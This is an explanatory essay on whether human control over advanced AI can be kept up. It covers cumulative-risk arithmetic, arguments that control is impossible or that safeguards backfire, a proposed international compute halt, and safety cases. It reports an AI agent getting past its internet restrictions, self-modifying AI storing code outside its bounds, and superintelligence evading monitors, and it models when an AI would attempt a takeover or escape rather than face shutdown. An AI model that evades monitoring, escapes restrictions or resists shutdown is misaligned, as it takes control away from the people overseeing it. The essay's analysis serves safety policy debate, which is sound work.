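Manual controls and physical keys would make an attack by an escaped AI harder, but nobody could be certain they would stop it. Yampolskiy thinks making AI safer in this way is not enough when failure is permanent. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), he and the lawyer Tam Hunt call for a pause in development. They argue that companies should have to prove their systems safe, and that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable with so much at stake.

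Nothing could meet that last demand. Hunt and Yampolskiy themselves write that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematicians' proofs, and a pause might fail too. People therefore have to compare the risks of their options. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent would leave an intolerable risk, but with 8 billion people alive it would save 400 million lives on average.

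Their argument about time is stronger. They follow the philosopher Toby Ord in saying that people must count the risk from AI over every future decade, not just the next one or two.

### How risk adds up over time

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

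Now suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every year. The total is about

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

however long people wait. The table compares these cases with two slower declines.

| What happens to a yearly risk that starts at 1% | Total over 10 years | Total over 100 years | Total over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| It falls by a hundredth each year | 9.2% | 47% | 63% |
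| It falls by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| It halves each year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Safeguards have to improve quickly to produce the results in the lower rows, because AI is improving too. Suppose more capable AI would double the yearly risk each year if safeguards stayed the same. Safeguards that improved enough to halve the risk each year would only keep it at 1 per cent, which gives a total risk of 63 per cent over a century. If they cut it by two-thirds each year instead, the yearly risk would fall by a third each year and the total would be about 3 per cent. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether better safeguards can reduce the risk faster than growing capability increases it.

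The initial risk also matters. If the risk were 30 per cent in the first year and then halved annually, the total risk would still be about 49 per cent. Yampolskiy expects people to get only one chance at his worst case, a self-improving superintelligence, though they may get several at easier versions of the problem.

But not every uncertainty builds up over time, which gives walls a further advantage over guards. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a wall has no flaws. If they are right, it will still have none in a hundred years, as long as nobody alters it and nothing wears out. The total risk from flaws over the century is then 1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent that would build up from an independent 1 per cent risk each year.

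### Perpetual motion and repair

Yampolskiy compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine, partly because he expects AI to keep changing. According to *Why They Disagree*, he argues that a self-modifying AI can store parts of its code elsewhere in the environment, so nobody can guarantee how it will behave. He also expects AI to keep meeting people with bad intentions.

The comparison does fit the top row of the table. Even a small constant risk eventually leads to failure, just as slight friction eventually stops a machine that receives no new energy. But a church clock can run for centuries because people wind it and replace the worn parts. Control might last in the same way if people could repair each weakness before it led to disaster.

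The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects something like this. He argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. *Why They Disagree* finds that he and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, which would require that some people survive them.

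### Could people keep correcting a world of machines?

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue that, in the long run, no process of correction could keep up with machinery that keeps learning and can maintain itself and make its own replacement parts without people. Their argument applies even if the machinery is not hostile.

1. The parts of this machinery change as it learns and rebuilds itself.
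2. Parts that happen to affect the world in ways that help them survive and multiply become more common. Nobody has to plan this, just as bacteria do not plan to resist antibiotics.
3. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. For example, making silicon for computer chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C.
4. A control system would have to detect the machinery's effects on the world, predict their consequences and correct the harmful ones. It would miss some, because the world is far more complicated than any model of it inside the machinery.
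5. The effects it missed would build up until people could no longer live on Earth.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen adds that correction could make matters worse by removing only the harmful changes it can detect, which leaves the hidden ones to spread.

Critics object that a superintelligence with good motives would notice the drift and prevent it. Ellen replies that this assumes the control that is in dispute. Another objection is that societies can resist a material incentive for many generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen thinks such comparisons ignore what is different about machines that can reproduce and rebuild themselves. The example shows that selection for material advantage does not always win quickly, but it is weak evidence about machines.

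The step from incomplete control to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable without controlling every molecule of air. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the control people can achieve exceeds the control they need. To show that it does not, someone would have to estimate both, and the five steps include neither estimate.

Selection also needs variation, and computers can copy software extremely accurately. If each copy carries a suitable 256-bit check number, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of passing as intact. Such checks would almost eliminate copying errors, but not changes from learning or hardware wear. The argument therefore applies best to machinery that people have allowed to learn and reproduce freely.

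One critic concludes that Landry and Ellen may have shown that building such machinery is unwise, but not that controlling it is logically impossible. Ellen answers that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safeguards can do harm if they are bound to fail eventually. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher before she falls.

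Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. **Comparison:** safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. **Common decency:** people should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

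It follows that people should not provide the safety measures.

Suppose, for example, that the damage an AI would do if it failed doubles every year. Without a safeguard, it fails in year two and does 4 units of damage. With the safeguard, any failure comes in year five and does 32 units. The safeguard lowers the expected damage only if it also cuts the chance of failure below 4/32, or 12.5 per cent, so it has to prevent most failures rather than just delay them.

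Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies.

| Reply | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Safety can improve faster than the danger grows | Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes precision that destruction does not |
| People can limit the damage when AI fails | Repairing damage is harder than causing it, and some of these measures also delay failure until AI is more powerful |
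| People can learn from one failure how to prevent the next | The same argument applies to the next failure, and institutions learn slowly |
| AI may do enough good to outweigh a final disaster | The benefits are speculative, and so are the harms that might cancel them |
| If disaster is coming anyway, people should still prevent smaller ones on the way | Disaster is not certain, and AI that seems safe may attract money that brings it sooner |

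They add that safety has to stay ahead of danger all the time. If the two were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the result would be.

These answers justify pessimism, but they do not prove that failure is certain. If human and device errors meant that the yearly risk of failure never fell below 0.01 per cent, failure would be certain over unlimited time. Over a century at that minimum, however, the chance of failure would be about 1 per cent.

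The premise that later failures are worse also has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Once an AI can kill everyone, delaying its failure cannot add to the deaths among people already alive, and it gives them more years of life. They respond that an AI might do something worse than kill people, such as torture them forever. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that could cause a large disaster but not extinction, because failure at that stage might stop people from building something worse.

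Whether the comparison premise holds depends on what the safety measure does. Chalk helps a climber go higher, but a rule against climbing any further would keep her lower. "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" concedes that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because she could also grab them to slow her fall.

People can also learn from failures much smaller than 10,000 deaths. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A monitor that reveals minor failures can lead people to stop early, while a safeguard that hides them lets developers continue with more confidence than they should have, as Cappelen and colleagues fear.

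### What an imperfect defence can buy

The most obvious benefit is time, though its value depends on how people use it. Suppose a future system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and research can reduce that chance by a tenth each year. A five-year delay would lower the risk to about 12 per cent. Without the research, the delay would only postpone the danger.

Defences also produce evidence about an AI's motives. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI is hostile. Their monitor has a 50 per cent chance of raising an alarm if it is hostile and a 1 per cent chance if it is not. After an alarm, the probability that the AI is hostile rises to

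(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85 per cent.

If there is no alarm, the probability that the system is hostile falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. But a superintelligence might evade the monitor so well that the chance of an alarm was 1 per cent whether or not it was hostile. The probability would then stay at 10 per cent with or without an alarm. Evidence from monitoring is most useful before the capability gap becomes very wide.

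A defence may even stop an AI from trying. An AI might value taking over at 100, continuing to cooperate at 20, and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. It would then expect to gain from an attempt only if its chance of success were above 20 per cent. A defence that lowered the chance from 50 to 10 per cent would deter it, even though an attempt could still succeed.

Deterrence depends on the AI having something to lose. If it expected people to replace it next week whatever it did, it might see almost no value in cooperating, and even a very small chance of escape would be worth taking. A superintelligence confident of winning would not be deterred either. Deterrence is therefore more promising for systems capable enough to plan an escape but not sure that it would work.

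Systems short of superintelligence will probably come first, and a defence that holds against them is valuable even if it fails later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's leading models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These escape attempts can find weaknesses that current models would exploit, but like any red-teaming, they are weaker evidence about a more capable attacker.

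Carlsmith hopes that such systems will also speed up safety research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that people should rely on this. They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable of solving it may be too dangerous to use.

### The case for a halt

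Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They think that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They do not claim that a superintelligence could never be safe. They propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades.

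The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train an AI.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI systems and could develop specialised ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

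To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how people used them. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt its project.

The agreement would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose the ban because better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, and developers could train it without seeking permission. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, perhaps including those in people's homes.

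Some people would prefer to build defences now and pause later if necessary. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders would always get ahead in time. They also argue that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, governments would have to control the system's use as well as any new training, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

The halt cannot be guaranteed either. Scher and colleagues list secret government projects and countries outside the agreement as threats to it, and concede that new methods needing less computing power could undermine it. If a secret project had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each year, its chance of succeeding within 30 years would be about 45 per cent. Governments could also misuse the surveillance powers the agreement gives them, though Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk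 of tyranny.

They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. If the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

The halt would end when the danger had fallen enough. Possible conditions include a record of several years of solving alignment problems, and expert agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. If Yampolskiy is right that lasting control is impossible, nobody could honestly meet such conditions, and the halt would have to be permanent. His own proposal, a pause while people consider what to do, is weaker than his argument would justify.

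### The case for proceeding step by step

The main alternative is to let development continue whenever developers can justify the next step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore does not have to guarantee safety, but it must set out the evidence and reasoning for others to examine.

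For a training run, the developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, describe the barriers that prevent it, report attempts to break through them, and explain how staff would respond if the barriers failed. A critic could then object to a particular step instead of arguing about whether AI in general is safe.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continued a leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". It conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. Thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would be a great improvement.

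By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* then proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be how well people could monitor the model. The company added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

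OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. But a small improvement in prediction does not necessarily make a model more dangerous by the same amount. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

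Approving one step at a time also lets small risks add up, as they did over the delivery robot's many trips. Fifty training runs, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, would carry a combined risk of about 39 per cent, so regulators would have to limit the combined risk across all companies.

Safety cases and a halt are compatible in principle, since governments could require a convincing safety case before lifting a halt. In practice, the two proposals differ on who decides. OpenAI has its own advisory group review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. Scher and colleagues would give the decision to a council of governments, with inspectors to check that nobody went ahead without permission.

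InfoCom points out that OpenAI's proposal does not settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Without them, a company that found its own safety case unconvincing could stop training while a less cautious rival continued.
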